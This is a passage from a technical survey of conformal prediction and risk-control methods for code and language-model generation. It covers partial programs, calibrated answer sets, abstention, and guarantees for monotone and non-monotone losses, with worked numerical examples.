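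Refusing a task is the same as returning a bare hole, so the 30% refusal rate can be compared with RisCoSet's 50.6% removal at a guaranteed coverage of 81%. The comparison favors CodeRefuser, which counts a failure only if all three attempts are wrong. CodeRefuser also refused many tasks unnecessarily. For this model on MBPP, fewer than half of the tasks it refused had more than a 20% chance that all three attempts would fail. Even so, a refusal is easy to understand, and the programs the user receives are complete.

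If the tool refuses tasks, users will probably care most about how often the programs they receive are wrong. Jeong and colleagues control this rate directly. With OpenAI's older GPT-3.5-Turbo on MBPP, 49% of programs were wrong when the tool answered every question. When it could refuse, it answered 58% of the questions, and about 15% of those answers were wrong. However, part of its score came from tests based on the reference solution, which a programmer asking for new code doesn't have.

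Another option is to return several complete programs. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Deep Generative Models via Reduction to Conformal Regression* (2025) describes a method for sampling small sets in which, for example, at least one program passes all the tests. A user can run these programs and compare their behaviour, which is impossible when a program contains a hole.

Partial programs are most helpful when the mistake is small and the tool finds it. In one HumanEval example from Xu and colleagues, RisCoSet removes a single node from a faulty program, and filling the hole correctly repairs it. Two examples from APPS need holes of three and seven nodes. A programmer could plausibly fill such holes faster than they could find the mistake without help. But these examples were selected, and RisCoSet removes 82% of the code on average, so it cannot produce many like them.

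Nobody seems to have tested how programmers work with calibrated partial programs. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, 2023) provides the nearest evidence. It compared plain code completions with two kinds of highlighting in a study of 30 programmers. One kind marked the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability, and the other marked the tokens that a programmer was most likely to edit. The participants preferred highlights that were granular, informative, easy to interpret and not overwhelming, and a hole that covers most of a function has none of these qualities. A hole also removes code that was correct, whereas a mistaken highlight leaves it on the screen. A tool could instead show the complete program and shade the part that RisCoSet would have removed. The guarantee would then apply to the unshaded code, and the user could still read and run the rest.

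## Sets of sampled text answers

A code tool can safely return a partial program that consists of a single hole, because it always includes a correct program. Free text has no equivalent, because even if a tool returns every answer it draws from a language model, they may all be wrong. A text tool also tends to have several parameters, which control how many answers it draws, which ones it discards and when it stops.

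### Choosing how many answers to draw

The simplest rule draws m answers and returns them all, so m is its only parameter. Increasing m can only add answers, so the PAC algorithm of Park and colleagues works with a small change. For each calibration question, the developer draws answers until one is correct and records how many it took.

With 100 calibration questions and α = δ = 10%, at most five errors are allowed. Suppose the six largest counts are "more than 20", "more than 20", 17, 14, 12 and 9. The developer sets m to 9, which fails on five questions. Whoever checks the answers can stop at the first correct one, because later answers do not affect the count.

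The drawback is that every question gets nine answers, even if the model is almost sure to get it right the first time. Many of the nine will be repeats.

### Sampling, rejecting and stopping

Quach and colleagues designed Conformal Language Modeling to return shorter lists. The tool draws answers one at a time and applies three thresholds:

1. It discards an answer if its quality score is too low. The score is the model's probability for the answer, adjusted for length.
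2. It discards an answer that is too similar to one already on the list.
3. It stops when a confidence score for the whole list is high enough, or after 20 draws.

The Sum version of the confidence score adds up the quality scores of the answers on the list, and the Max version uses the highest of those scores.

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia. The tool discards repeated answers and those with quality below 0.2, and stops when the qualities of the answers it has kept sum to at least 0.6. The model generates "Sydney" (quality 0.45), "Sydney" again, "Melbourne" (0.15) and then "Canberra" (0.25). The tool keeps the first "Sydney" and "Canberra", which brings the sum to 0.70, so it stops and returns those two answers, of which "Canberra" is correct.

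If the developer lowers the minimum quality to 0.1, the tool keeps "Melbourne", the sum reaches 0.60, and the tool stops before it draws "Canberra". It now misses the correct answer, even though it discards fewer answers. With this confidence score, the loss is therefore not monotone even when the developer changes only the quality threshold.

Quach and colleagues calibrate the three thresholds with Learn Then Test. They draw 20 answers for each calibration question and check them all, which lets them replay the rules for any combination of thresholds. Each combination gets its own binomial p-value, and Pareto testing uses separate data to choose the order of the tests. Among the certified combinations, they pick one that gives short lists and few draws after the first correct answer.

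They tested the method in 2023 on three tasks, with δ at 5% and 100 random splits of the data:

- For trivia questions, Meta's LLaMA-13B wrote the answers.
- For news summaries, they used a version of Google's T5 with about 3 billion parameters. A summary counted as acceptable if its wording overlapped enough with a human one.
- For chest X-ray reports, they combined an image model with the smallest version of GPT-2.

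The average risk never exceeded the target. The main baseline simply returned the first m answers. On trivia questions, Sum and Max gave sets less than half as large as the baseline's, averaged over the range of risk limits. On the two tasks with longer texts, the baseline's sets were about as small as theirs, but it wasted more draws than Max.

These models were weak by current standards. The paper's X-ray examples use α = 70%, so up to 70% of the sets could lack an acceptable report. In one example, the automatic check accepted a report that put scarring in the wrong lung, because the check's labels do not record left or right.

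A list that contains one correct report may still contain many false sentences. Quach and colleagues therefore highlight sentences that are likely to be true, and limit the probability that any highlighted sentence is false. The loss here is the any-false-item loss from the section on multi-label problems, which is monotone in the confidence threshold for sentences. They calibrate this threshold on all 20 answers for each question. The final list is a subset of those answers, so any false highlighted sentence in the list is also in the full 20. If each guarantee fails with probability at most δ, both hold with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

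### Why two parameters do not give a single order

The problem with "Melbourne" arose because a filter affected when the tool stopped. But even if the parameters do not interact, having two of them means that their settings can no longer all be ranked in a single order from safest to riskiest.

A tool can draw a fixed number of answers and return only those above a minimum quality. Drawing fewer answers or raising the minimum increases the risk of returning no correct answer. The table compares two settings on two questions, each with only one correct answer among the model's first ten.

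| Setting | Correct answer is the 7th draw, with quality 0.8 | Correct answer is the 2nd draw, with quality 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 draws, minimum quality 0.5 | returned | discarded |
| 4 draws, minimum quality 0.1 | never drawn | returned |

Neither setting is safer on both questions. If 8% of all questions resemble the one on the left, 3% resemble the one on the right, and both settings succeed on the rest, the risks are 3% for ten draws and 8% for four. Swapping the two shares swaps the risks. The developer cannot tell which setting is safer from the settings alone or by ranking them by average set size.

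Some pairs of settings do have a clear order. Four draws with a minimum of 0.5 is bolder than both settings in the table. A developer can therefore choose in advance a path through the grid on which no step adds draws or lowers the minimum. If the developer uses the same draws for every setting, the sets along this path are nested and the original PAC threshold rule applies. But the path may miss the best combination, so Quach and colleagues use data to find promising settings.

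### Calibrating one parameter at a time

*Conformal Generative Modeling with Improved Sample Efficiency through Sequential Greedy Filtering* (Kladny, Schölkopf and Muehlebach, 2024) keeps the three decisions but calibrates them one after another. Its method, SCOPE-Gen, first draws a list of answers. It then picks answers from this list in order of how much they differ from those already picked, and stops at a threshold. Finally, it picks from the shortened list in order of quality and stops at another threshold. Loosening the threshold in any step only adds answers, so each step has a single ordered parameter.

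The final list contains a correct answer only if the first step draws one and neither filter removes every correct answer. The probability of success is therefore a product:

P(success) = P(a correct answer is drawn) × P(one survives the diversity filter, given that one was drawn) × P(one survives the quality filter, given that one survived the diversity filter).

For α = 30%, the product has to be at least 70%. In their main experiments, Kladny and colleagues allow an error rate of about 24.8% for drawing answers and 3.5% for each filter, which gives 0.752 × 0.965 × 0.965 ≈ 0.70. They calibrate each step on a separate part of the data, and each filter only on examples where a correct answer remains after the earlier steps.

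SCOPE-Gen mainly reduces the number of answers that must be checked. For each calibration example, it uses only the position of the first correct answer, so the checker can stop after finding it. Conformal Language Modeling requires a check of every answer, because some settings discard the first correct answer and keep a later one. The reduction matters most when a radiologist has to do the checking.

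The table gives averages for α = 30% and 600 calibration examples. In the molecule task, a model has to restore an atom removed from a drug-like compound.

| Task | Checks per example, Conformal Language Modeling | Checks per example, SCOPE-Gen | Set size, Conformal Language Modeling | Set size, SCOPE-Gen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trivia questions | 6.6 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| X-ray reports | 20.0 | 4.2 | 14.4 | 7.4 |
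| News summaries | 20.0 | 3.5 | 6.7 | 3.7 |
| Molecules | 19.3 | 8.6 | 17.4 | 9.4 |

For X-ray reports, this reduces the total number of checks from 12,000 to about 2,500. Limiting Conformal Language Modeling to ten draws also halves the number of checks, but it then certified nothing in 82% of the X-ray calibrations, compared with 24% at 20 draws. SCOPE-Gen certified nothing in 20%.

Part of SCOPE-Gen's advantage in set size comes from its weaker guarantee. It limits only the average risk over calibration sets, while Conformal Language Modeling gives a PAC guarantee. To compare the methods, Kladny and colleagues ran Conformal Language Modeling at stricter levels that imply the same average limit, which makes its sets larger. For α = 30%, the risk limit ranged from about 25.5% with δ = 6% to about 28.6% with δ = 2%.

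SCOPE-Gen could give a PAC guarantee too, although Kladny and colleagues do not develop this version. If the developer calibrated each step with the binomial error budget at level δ/3, all three steps, and therefore the product, would stay within their limits with probability at least 1 − δ. The thresholds would be more cautious, but the checker could still stop at the first correct answer.

Generative Prediction Sets (GPS), the method in *Conformal Prediction Sets for Deep Generative Models via Reduction to Conformal Regression*, has no filters and varies the number of draws by question. A small predictor uses the prompt to estimate f, the chance that any one answer will be correct. If the estimate is right, m draws all fail with probability (1 − f)ᵐ, so GPS needs the smallest m for which this is at most α. For α = 10%, that is 3 draws if f is 0.6, 7 if f is 0.3 and 45 if f is 0.05.

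The estimates may be wrong, so GPS adds a correction. For each calibration question, the developer records how many more draws the model needed than the predictor estimated. The correction is a high quantile of these shortfalls. If it is two draws, the tool draws 5 answers for the easy question and 9 for the middling one. The hard question would need 47, which is over the limit of 25, so the tool does not answer it.

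The correction is a single parameter whose values are ordered, because raising it can only add answers to the set. The GPS experiments run conformal prediction at a stricter level, using Vovk's result on tolerance regions, to match the PAC guarantee of Conformal Language Modeling. With this calibration, GPS produces PAC prediction sets, though they are not called that.

In most of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, GPS drew fewer answers than Conformal Language Modeling, especially on MATH, a collection of competition problems. For α of 30% or more, when both methods answered nearly every question, their sets were about the same size. GPS also fixes the number of draws before it starts, so it can request them all at once. Its success depends on its predictor, which had only 150 training examples on MBPP, the Python benchmark from the last section, and did less well there.

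Researchers now apply similar stopping rules within a single answer. Reasoning models write long chains of thought, and stopping early saves computation but may reduce accuracy. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) describes Thought Calibration, a method that trains small classifiers on the model's internal states and uses Learn Then Test to set the stopping threshold. The paper compares learned stopping rules with a fixed token limit that has passed the same kind of risk test. A token limit is a single number, but more tokens are not always safer, since a model may replace a correct answer with a wrong one as it continues reasoning.

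### When none of the sampled answers is correct

Suppose a tool may draw at most 20 answers, and on 15% of questions none of them is correct. Every set the tool can return is a subset of those 20 answers, so every setting has a risk of at least 15%. If the developer asks for α = 10%, no setting can meet that target.

A valid procedure will nearly always detect this. With 1,000 calibration questions and δ = 10%, it can allow at most 87 errors, but even returning all 20 answers would fail on about 150 questions. Learn Then Test therefore certifies nothing, and the PAC rule finds no valid threshold. With sampled answers, neither method can fall back on returning all labels.

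A slightly higher α does not help either, because the test needs a margin. If exactly 150 of the 1,000 questions have no correct answer, the lowest α the developer could certify is about 16.5%. If 15 of 100 questions have none, it is about 21%.

Drawing more answers lowers the floor on the risk, but with diminishing returns. Suppose the model never answers 5% of questions correctly, so the risk can't fall below 5% however many answers are drawn. On another 12% of questions, each draw has a 1% chance of being right. Twenty draws then leave about 15% of all questions without a correct answer, and 100 draws leave about 9.5%. Although that is just below 10%, returning all 100 answers would still usually fail the test with 1,000 calibration questions.

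*Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* proposes estimating a "minimum achievable risk level" before calibrating. The developer counts the calibration questions for which no sampled answer is correct and divides by n + 1. The paper's coverage guarantee applies only to target risk levels at or above this estimate. The method then sets one threshold on a reliability score and returns every sampled answer that reaches it.

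The paper tests this with 20 draws on six collections of questions and five open models, the largest being Qwen3-14B. Coverage met the target above the estimated floor but generally fell short below it. Changing the reliability score affected the size of the sets much more than their coverage. The models are well behind the best systems of late 2026, which would have a lower floor on the same questions.

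The estimated floor is useful to report, but it can be too low by chance. Suppose the true floor is 10.5%, α is 10%, and there are 1,000 calibration questions. The method accepts a threshold if at most 99 questions fail, which is possible on about 29% of calibration sets. The target then looks feasible, even though every possible prediction set has a risk above 10%. Under the binomial budget of 87 errors, this would happen only about 3% of the time. The paper describes its calibration as "learn-then-test", but it has no δ and controls only the average risk over calibration sets.

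A tool can also meet a strict target by reporting on some questions that the answer could be anything. In the example with a 15% floor and α = 10%, a tool that could identify exactly which questions had no correct draw would need to do this on only 5% of questions. A tool that chose questions at random would need to do it on a third of them, since 15% × 2/3 = 10%. How close a tool gets to 5% depends on the quality of its uncertainty estimates.

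GPS does this by declining questions that seem to need too many draws. On MATH, GPT-4o-mini produced a correct answer within 25 draws about 85% of the time. Conformal Language Modeling certified no setting below α = 20%, and certified one reliably only from α = 25%. The GPS paper attributes this gap to filters that discard correct answers. The margin for sampling error probably also contributes. Even without filters, a setting with a true risk of 15% needs about 170 calibration questions to pass half the time at α = 20% and δ = 5%. The better version of GPS could work at α close to 10% by declining selected questions. It still gave a set with a correct answer on at least 45% of the questions in MATH, GSM8K (a collection of school arithmetic problems), and TriviaQA.

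Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025), add a label for "everything else" to the prediction set. To decide when to include it, they estimate the chance that the right answer has not appeared. They group answers with the same meaning and use the Good–Turing estimate, which is the number of answers seen exactly once divided by the number of draws. If ten draws give 42 six times, 40 twice, and 44 and 48 once each, the estimate is 2/10, or 20%.

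They also estimate how much one more draw would help, using the number of answers seen exactly twice. Here there is one such answer, so the estimate is 2 × 1/10², or two percentage points. The tool keeps drawing only while the expected gain is large enough. Conformal calibration corrects for errors in these estimates, but again the guarantee holds only on average.

On GSM8K with a coverage target of 95%, the sets from Noorani and colleagues included the label "everything else" 16% of the time, compared with 70% for Conformal Language Modeling and 61% for SCOPE-Gen, with the same average number of draws. The other two methods were not built for this label, so Noorani and colleagues had to add it. They used only 300 problems, and the results varied a lot between random splits.

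The floor comes from limiting the number of candidates, so it also affects methods that search for likely answers instead of sampling. Deutschmann, Alberts and Rodríguez Martínez (2024), in *Conformal Autoregressive Generation*, study *beam search*, which builds several sequences at once and keeps a fixed number of the most probable ones at each step. For a model that predicts the products of chemical reactions, the five best sequences included the right one 64% of the time, so no way of choosing among those five can find the right one more often than that.

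Their alternative lets the number of sequences vary. At each step, the tool keeps every partial sequence whose score passes that step's threshold. If each of 50 steps keeps the right sequence at least 99.5% of the time, the whole search keeps it at least 78% of the time. This is well above the 64% maximum, but the tool may have to keep many more sequences.

### Returning a set or a single answer

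Someone who asks a factual question may not want five conflicting answers. *Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2023) instead lets the tool give one answer or say "I don't know", and limits the error rate among the questions it answers.

This rate can rise or fall as the tool becomes more cautious (see the section on multi-label problems). Lee and colleagues prove that it is monotone if the model's confidence score is perfectly calibrated, meaning that answers with a score of 0.8, for example, are right 80% of the time. Raising the threshold then removes the answers that are most often wrong, so the error rate among the remaining ones cannot rise. Language models' scores are not calibrated this well. If a model gives a popular misconception a high score, a stricter threshold may remove correct answers and keep the misconception.

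*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) derives a guarantee that also depends on accurate scores. The tool scores each part of an answer and accepts the answer if the product of the scores is at least 1 − α. For example, scores of 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96 multiply to about 0.91, which is enough for α = 10%. The proof that at least 90% of accepted answers are correct assumes that the product is the true probability of correctness, given everything generated so far. If the scores are too high, the error rate among accepted answers can exceed α.

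A developer could avoid the monotonicity problem by limiting the share of all questions that receive a wrong answer, counting "I don't know" as no error. This share never rises as the tool declines more questions, so the PAC threshold rule applies. But the share can be low even when many of the answers users see are wrong. If the tool answers 100 of 1,000 questions and gets 50 of those wrong, only 5% of all questions receive a wrong answer.

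Lee and colleagues count an answer as correct if it implies the reference answer, so "Tom Felton" can match "Thomas Andrew Felton". People have to judge this, which is expensive, so the method also uses a classifier to label additional answers. Raising the classifier's threshold can only reduce how often it labels a wrong answer as correct. Lee and colleagues therefore use the PAC prediction set algorithm to limit these labelling errors, then include that limit in their bound on the error rate among answered questions.

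The limit on the error rate was 25%, and δ was 2%. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the tool answered 73% of questions, and 16% of its answers were wrong. With Alpaca-7B, a small open model, it answered 32% and got 7% of those wrong. Both error rates are far below 25%, which suggests that the combined bounds are loose and the tool could have answered more questions. When the method required an exact match with the reference answer, it could not meet the limit for either model.

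If no threshold meets the target, the method returns the lowest error bound it found instead of returning nothing. The guarantee then applies to that bound, so a developer who set a 25% target has to check whether the guaranteed bound is 25% or a higher figure, such as 32%.

Whether a set or a single answer is more useful depends on how easily the user can check answers. Deutschmann and colleagues argue that sets suit tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing one. A chemist, for example, can test a short list of reaction products. For a trivia question, the user may have no better way to choose than to take the model's top-ranked answer. Lee and colleagues point out that picking one answer from a set like this can introduce selection bias. The guarantee covers the set, so it doesn't limit how often the chosen answer is wrong.

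## Conformal risk control with monotone and non-monotone losses

Several of the methods for sampled text, including SCOPE-Gen, limit the risk only on average over calibration sets. Conformal risk control is the general version of this approach. It has no δ, permits more errors than a PAC rule and usually returns smaller sets, but the risk with any one calibration set may well exceed α. Its proof needs a monotone loss, and two papers from 2026 extend it to non-monotone losses.

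### The selection rule

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended split conformal prediction from yes/no errors to any monotone loss with a known maximum. For losses between 0 and 1, their rule picks the boldest setting for which

(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where Lᵢ(λ) is the loss on the i-th calibration example. The extra 1 stands for the new example, whose loss is unknown and could be as high as 1. If no setting qualifies, the rule returns the safest one. (In their paper, larger λ gives larger sets.)

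With n = 100 and α = 10%, conformal risk control allows a total calibration loss of at most 9.1. For yes/no errors, this means it permits nine errors, while the PAC rule with δ = 10% permits five.

| | Conformal risk control | PAC rule, δ = 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors allowed in 100 | 9 | 5 |
| Average true miss rate | 9.9% | 5.9% |
| Chance that the true miss rate exceeds 10% | 45% | 5.8% |
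| Chance that it exceeds 12% | 23% | 1.5% |
| Chance that it exceeds 15% | 5.5% | 0.16% |

The smallest usable calibration set is also smaller, at nine examples instead of 22.

The proof for monotone losses has four steps.

1. Add the new example to the calibration set, and let λ′ be the boldest setting whose average loss over all n + 1 examples is at most α. Nobody can compute λ′, because it depends on the new example's label.
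2. The rule assumes the worst possible loss for the new example. Any setting that passes the rule therefore has an average loss of at most α over all n + 1 examples, so the chosen setting λ̂ is no bolder than λ′.
3. The loss on each example never falls as the setting becomes bolder, so the new example's loss at λ̂ is at most its loss at λ′.
4. λ′ does not depend on the order of the n + 1 examples, and the new example is equally likely to be any of them. Its expected loss at λ′ is therefore the average of the n + 1 losses, which is at most α.

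The proof also requires the safest setting to have a loss of at most α on every example, and a mild continuity condition.

The rule uses most of the permitted risk. If the losses are independent and rarely jump at the same setting, the average risk is at least α − 2/(n + 1), or about 8% in the example. The PAC margin shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (Bai and Ramdas, 2026) uses some of the remaining risk by calculating how much of the limit the rule leaves unused on each possible sample. With α = 15% and 50 calibration images from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the method raised the average risk from 14.21% to 14.95% and reduced the average set from 10.8 labels to 8.9.

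One of the original experiments used Natural Questions, a collection of search queries with answers from Wikipedia. The loss was one minus the best word overlap between any answer in the set and any reference answer, so adding an answer to the set can never increase the loss. With 2,500 calibration questions and α = 30%, the average risk over 1,000 random splits was 29.96%.

The original rule handles one parameter. Andéol and colleagues extend it to object detectors, where a confidence threshold decides which boxes remain and later parameters set the boxes' margins and class labels. They calibrate two versions of the confidence threshold. The cautious version assumes a loss of 1 for the new image, and the detector uses this version on new images. The optimistic version assumes a loss of 0 and is used only to calibrate the later parameters. This lets all the steps share one calibration set,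 whereas SCOPE-Gen needs separate data for each step. However, the method requires the losses to be monotone in every parameter.

### What the user gives up

In the example, 45% of developers get a tool that misses more than 10% of the time. A larger calibration set does not change that percentage much, but it brings these tools' miss rates closer to 10%.

These probabilities come from the exact distribution of the miss rate, which is known for yes/no errors with continuous scores, and are not part of the guarantee. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the guarantee fixes only the mean of this distribution, while the tail determines how often a bad calibration set occurs. For graded losses, there is no general formula for the tail. A procedure with a risk of 10.1% on 99% of calibration sets and zero on the rest would satisfy an average limit of 10%. This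 limit still restricts large overshoots a little, because a risk of 20% or more can occur on at most half of all calibration sets.

Checking the tool on test data adds more variation. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) gives the distribution of coverage measured on a finite test set. With 100 calibration requests and 100 test requests, the measured miss rate has a standard deviation of about 4.2 percentage points, compared with 3.0 for the true rate, so a measured rate of 14% would not be surprising.

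Checking whether a paper states a δ is a safer way to identify its guarantee than relying on the method's name. *IntroConformal* calls its calibration conformal risk control, but bases the procedure on Learn Then Test and sets δ. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) uses the same name for fixed sequence testing, and incorrectly describes the original method's guarantee as holding "with high probability".

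### Why the proof fails without monotonicity

Suppose photographs show ten kinds of animal, all equally common. Ten settings each always return a different single label, and an eleventh, the safest, returns all ten labels. The developer has one calibration photograph and sets α to 50%. A setting passes if it makes no error on it, because (0 + 1)/2 = 50%.

Whatever the photograph shows, one of the ten single-label settings outputs the correct label and passes. That setting is wrong on 90% of new photographs, so the average risk is 90% instead of 50%.

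The proof fails at step 3. Suppose the calibration photograph shows a cat, the new one shows a dog, and "dog" is the bolder setting. Each setting is wrong on one of the two photographs, so λ′ is "dog", while the rule picks "cat". "Cat" is more cautious than λ′, as shown in step 2, but its loss on the new photograph is 1, while the loss for λ′ is 0.

A larger calibration set reduces the problem, but more settings make it worse. For example, if n = 100, α = 10%, and every setting except a zero-risk fallback has a true risk of 15% with independent errors, each of those settings passes with probability 5.5%. The average risk is then 10.2% with 20 such settings and 14.1% with 50. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the average risk can come arbitrarily close to 1 with enough settings.

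The monotone replacement loss from the section on monotonicity also restores this guarantee, but makes the sets larger. For tools that return one sampled answer, *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* similarly bounds the answer's expected loss by a quantity that never rises as the threshold becomes stricter, and then follows the same proof.

Stopping at the first failure is enough for a PAC guarantee. In their appendix, Angelopoulos and colleagues study a rule for controlling average risk that amounts to the same scan: the average calibration loss must be acceptable at the chosen setting and at every safer one. They prove that this rule controls the average risk in the limit of large samples, but leave open whether a slightly stricter version does so for a finite sample.

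### Stability instead of monotonicity

In *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, Angelopoulos replaces step 3 with a condition on how much the choice depends on any single example. Given n + 1 labelled examples, we leave out each one in turn, calibrate the original rule on the other n, and average the losses on the left-out examples. We then calibrate a reference rule on all n + 1 examples and compute its average loss on them. The original rule is *β-stable* if the first average exceeds the second by at most β in expectation.

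The main theorem bounds the actual rule's expected loss by α if the reference rule's expected loss is at most α − β. The examples must be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information, and the rule must ignore their order. The result follows directly because, under these conditions, the average loss on removed examples has the same expectation as the loss on a new example. The theorem does not require the loss to be monotone or λ to be a single number.

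For monotone losses, β = 0, which recovers the original guarantee of conformal risk control. In the example with ten animals, the expected loss is 90% for removed photographs and 45% for the reference rule, so β is 45 percentage points.

The paper derives limits on β, or directly on the excess risk, for three kinds of problem:

- For any loss between 0 and 1, with a finite grid of settings, independent examples and a safest setting with zero loss, the excess is roughly proportional to 1/√n. With 1,000 examples and 100 settings, the formula gives 7.5 percentage points.
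- For losses that change smoothly with the setting, β is at most s/(t(n + 1)), where s is the steepest slope of any single loss and t is the minimum slope of the average loss where it crosses α. The average must also stay clearly above α at all bolder settings. If s is five times t and n = 1,000, β is at most 0.5 points.
- For tools that may decline to answer, β is at most 2 max(α, 1 − α)E[K]/(n + 1). K is the largest number of places that the threshold moves, in the ranking of examples by confidence, when the developer removes one example. K is small unless the error rate stays close to α over a long range of thresholds.

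For tools that decline questions, the error rate among answered questions exceeds α by at most β divided by the share of questions answered, not by at most β as the paper states. The division is needed because the paper's loss averages over all questions, including those the tool declines. If the tool answers half of them, the limit on the excess is 2β.

In practice, Angelopoulos estimates β by resampling the calibration data and measuring the difference directly. The developer then calibrates at α − β. This estimate has no finite-sample proof, so the corrected method is well motivated but not guaranteed.

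For a classifier on ImageNet with 1,000 calibration images and a target accuracy of 90% among answered images, the estimate of β was 0.6 points. Accuracy was just below 90% without a correction and slightly above 90% with it. In the polyp experiment from the section on multi-label problems, the correction made almost no difference. Learn Then Test, with δ = 10%, was more conservative in both experiments, and its results on ImageNet also varied more. This is expected of a method with a high-probability guarantee, as the paper acknowledges, so the comparison does not show that Learn Then Test is inefficient at providing that guarantee.

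### A correction for the number of settings

*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, by Aldirawi, Li and Guo, keeps the original rule and limits how far its average risk can exceed α. For m settings, independent examples and losses between 0 and 1, the excess is at most

D = √(log(2m)/2n) + 1/(2√(2n log(2m))).

The safest setting must have a true risk of at most α, but its loss may be higher on some examples.

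The proof bounds the largest gap between measured and true risk across all m settings. A setting that passes has a measured risk of at most α, so its true risk is at most α plus this gap. Hoeffding's inequality shows that the gap is at most D on average. The developer can therefore keep the average true risk at or below α by running the rule at α − D, provided that the safest setting has a true risk of at most α − D.

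With 100 settings, D is 5.6 percentage points for 1,000 examples, 1.8 for 10,000 and 0.56 for 100,000. Doubling the number of settings hardly changes D. If α = 10%, subtracting D leaves no allowable risk when there are fewer than 318 examples. If losses vary little at every setting, a variance-based version of the bound can be about five times smaller, but the developer must know an upper bound on that variance.

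Aldirawi, Li and Guo also prove that the excess can be of order √(log m / n) for this selection rule, though a different rule could do better. Their worst case has many independent settings slightly above the limit, much like the earlier example with ten bad settings.

They tested the correction on simulated multi-label data with α = 15% and on object detection in COCO photographs with α = 33%. The table shows how often the risk measured on test data exceeded α, and the average number of labels or boxes returned.

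| Method | Simulation: above α | Labels | COCO: above α | Boxes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original rule | 10.5% | 1.26 | 48% | 5.1 |
| Stability correction | 3.2% | 1.14 | 45% | not given |
| Monotone replacement loss | 0% | 1.07 | 2% | 12.6 |
| Correction D | 0% | 0.64 | 1% | 8.7 |

The simulation's loss penalizes false labels, and the safest setting returns no labels, so an average set size of 0.64 labels is a sign of caution rather than the advantage the paper presents it as. The monotone replacement loss also stayed below the limit every time and returned more labels.

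In the COCO experiment, D is about 3.8 points, so the corrected rule used a risk target of roughly 29%. The safest setting had a measured risk of about 32%, so the condition for the exact guarantee almost certainly failed. The average risk was still about 31%, below the original limit.

Neither experiment includes Learn Then Test, but a calculation for yes/no errors suggests that it would compare well. With 1,000 examples, 100 settings and α = 10%, the corrected rule uses a risk target of 4.4% and permits 42 errors. A developer could instead use Learn Then Test with a risk limit of 9.09% and δ = 1%. Even if the risk were 100% in the 1% of cases where it exceeds the limit, the average would be at most 0.99 × 9.09% + 1% = 10%. Fixed sequence testing then permits about 70 errors, and the Bonferroni correction permits just under 60. Both methods guarantee the average risk and also limit the risk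 with high probability, as long as the fallback setting is within the limit too.

### Choosing a guarantee for a generation task

An average guarantee makes sense when harm is proportional to the number of errors. If every failed request takes a support team ten minutes to handle, a tool that fails on 11% of requests is only slightly worse than one that fails on 9%, and the expected time lost depends only on the average failure rate. *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025), which applies conformal risk control to language models, lists latency and excess cost among the quantities a developer could limit this way. It also lists safety violations, but a high-probability guarantee seems more appropriate for those if the deployed system must not exceed the limit.

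The number of calibrations also matters. A company that calibrates a separate text generator for each of 500 customers can expect good and bad calibration sets to balance out overall, though an individual customer may still get a bad one. If a developer calibrates a coding tool once and uses it for a year, a bad calibration set affects every request, with no others to offset it.

With very little data, an average guarantee may be the only option. Fifteen calibration examples are too few for the PAC rule at α = δ = 10%, but conformal risk control can choose a threshold that gives no errors on them. The true miss rate would then exceed 10% for about 21% of calibration sets. With 10,000 examples, conformal risk control permits 999 errors and the PAC rule permits 961, so the stronger guarantee requires only slightly fewer calibration errors.

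For monotone yes/no losses, the PAC rule at δ = 10% also satisfies the average guarantee, because it allows fewer errors on the same data than conformal risk control does and so never picks a less conservative threshold. In general, a PAC guarantee does not imply the average guarantee.

When the loss is not monotone, Learn Then Test is usually the simpler choice, because fixed sequence testing needs no estimate of stability and no correction for the number of settings. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) uses it for this reason. Its method lets a language model stop its computation early, which can limit the harm from wrong examples in the prompt, and the measured risk rose and fell with the stopping threshold for many models and datasets. The stability approach is more attractive when an average guarantee is enough and the loss changes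 smoothly, as with polyp images. Generated answers are often right or wrong as a whole, so a small change in a threshold can move the loss on a request from 0 to 1, and the result for smooth losses does not apply.
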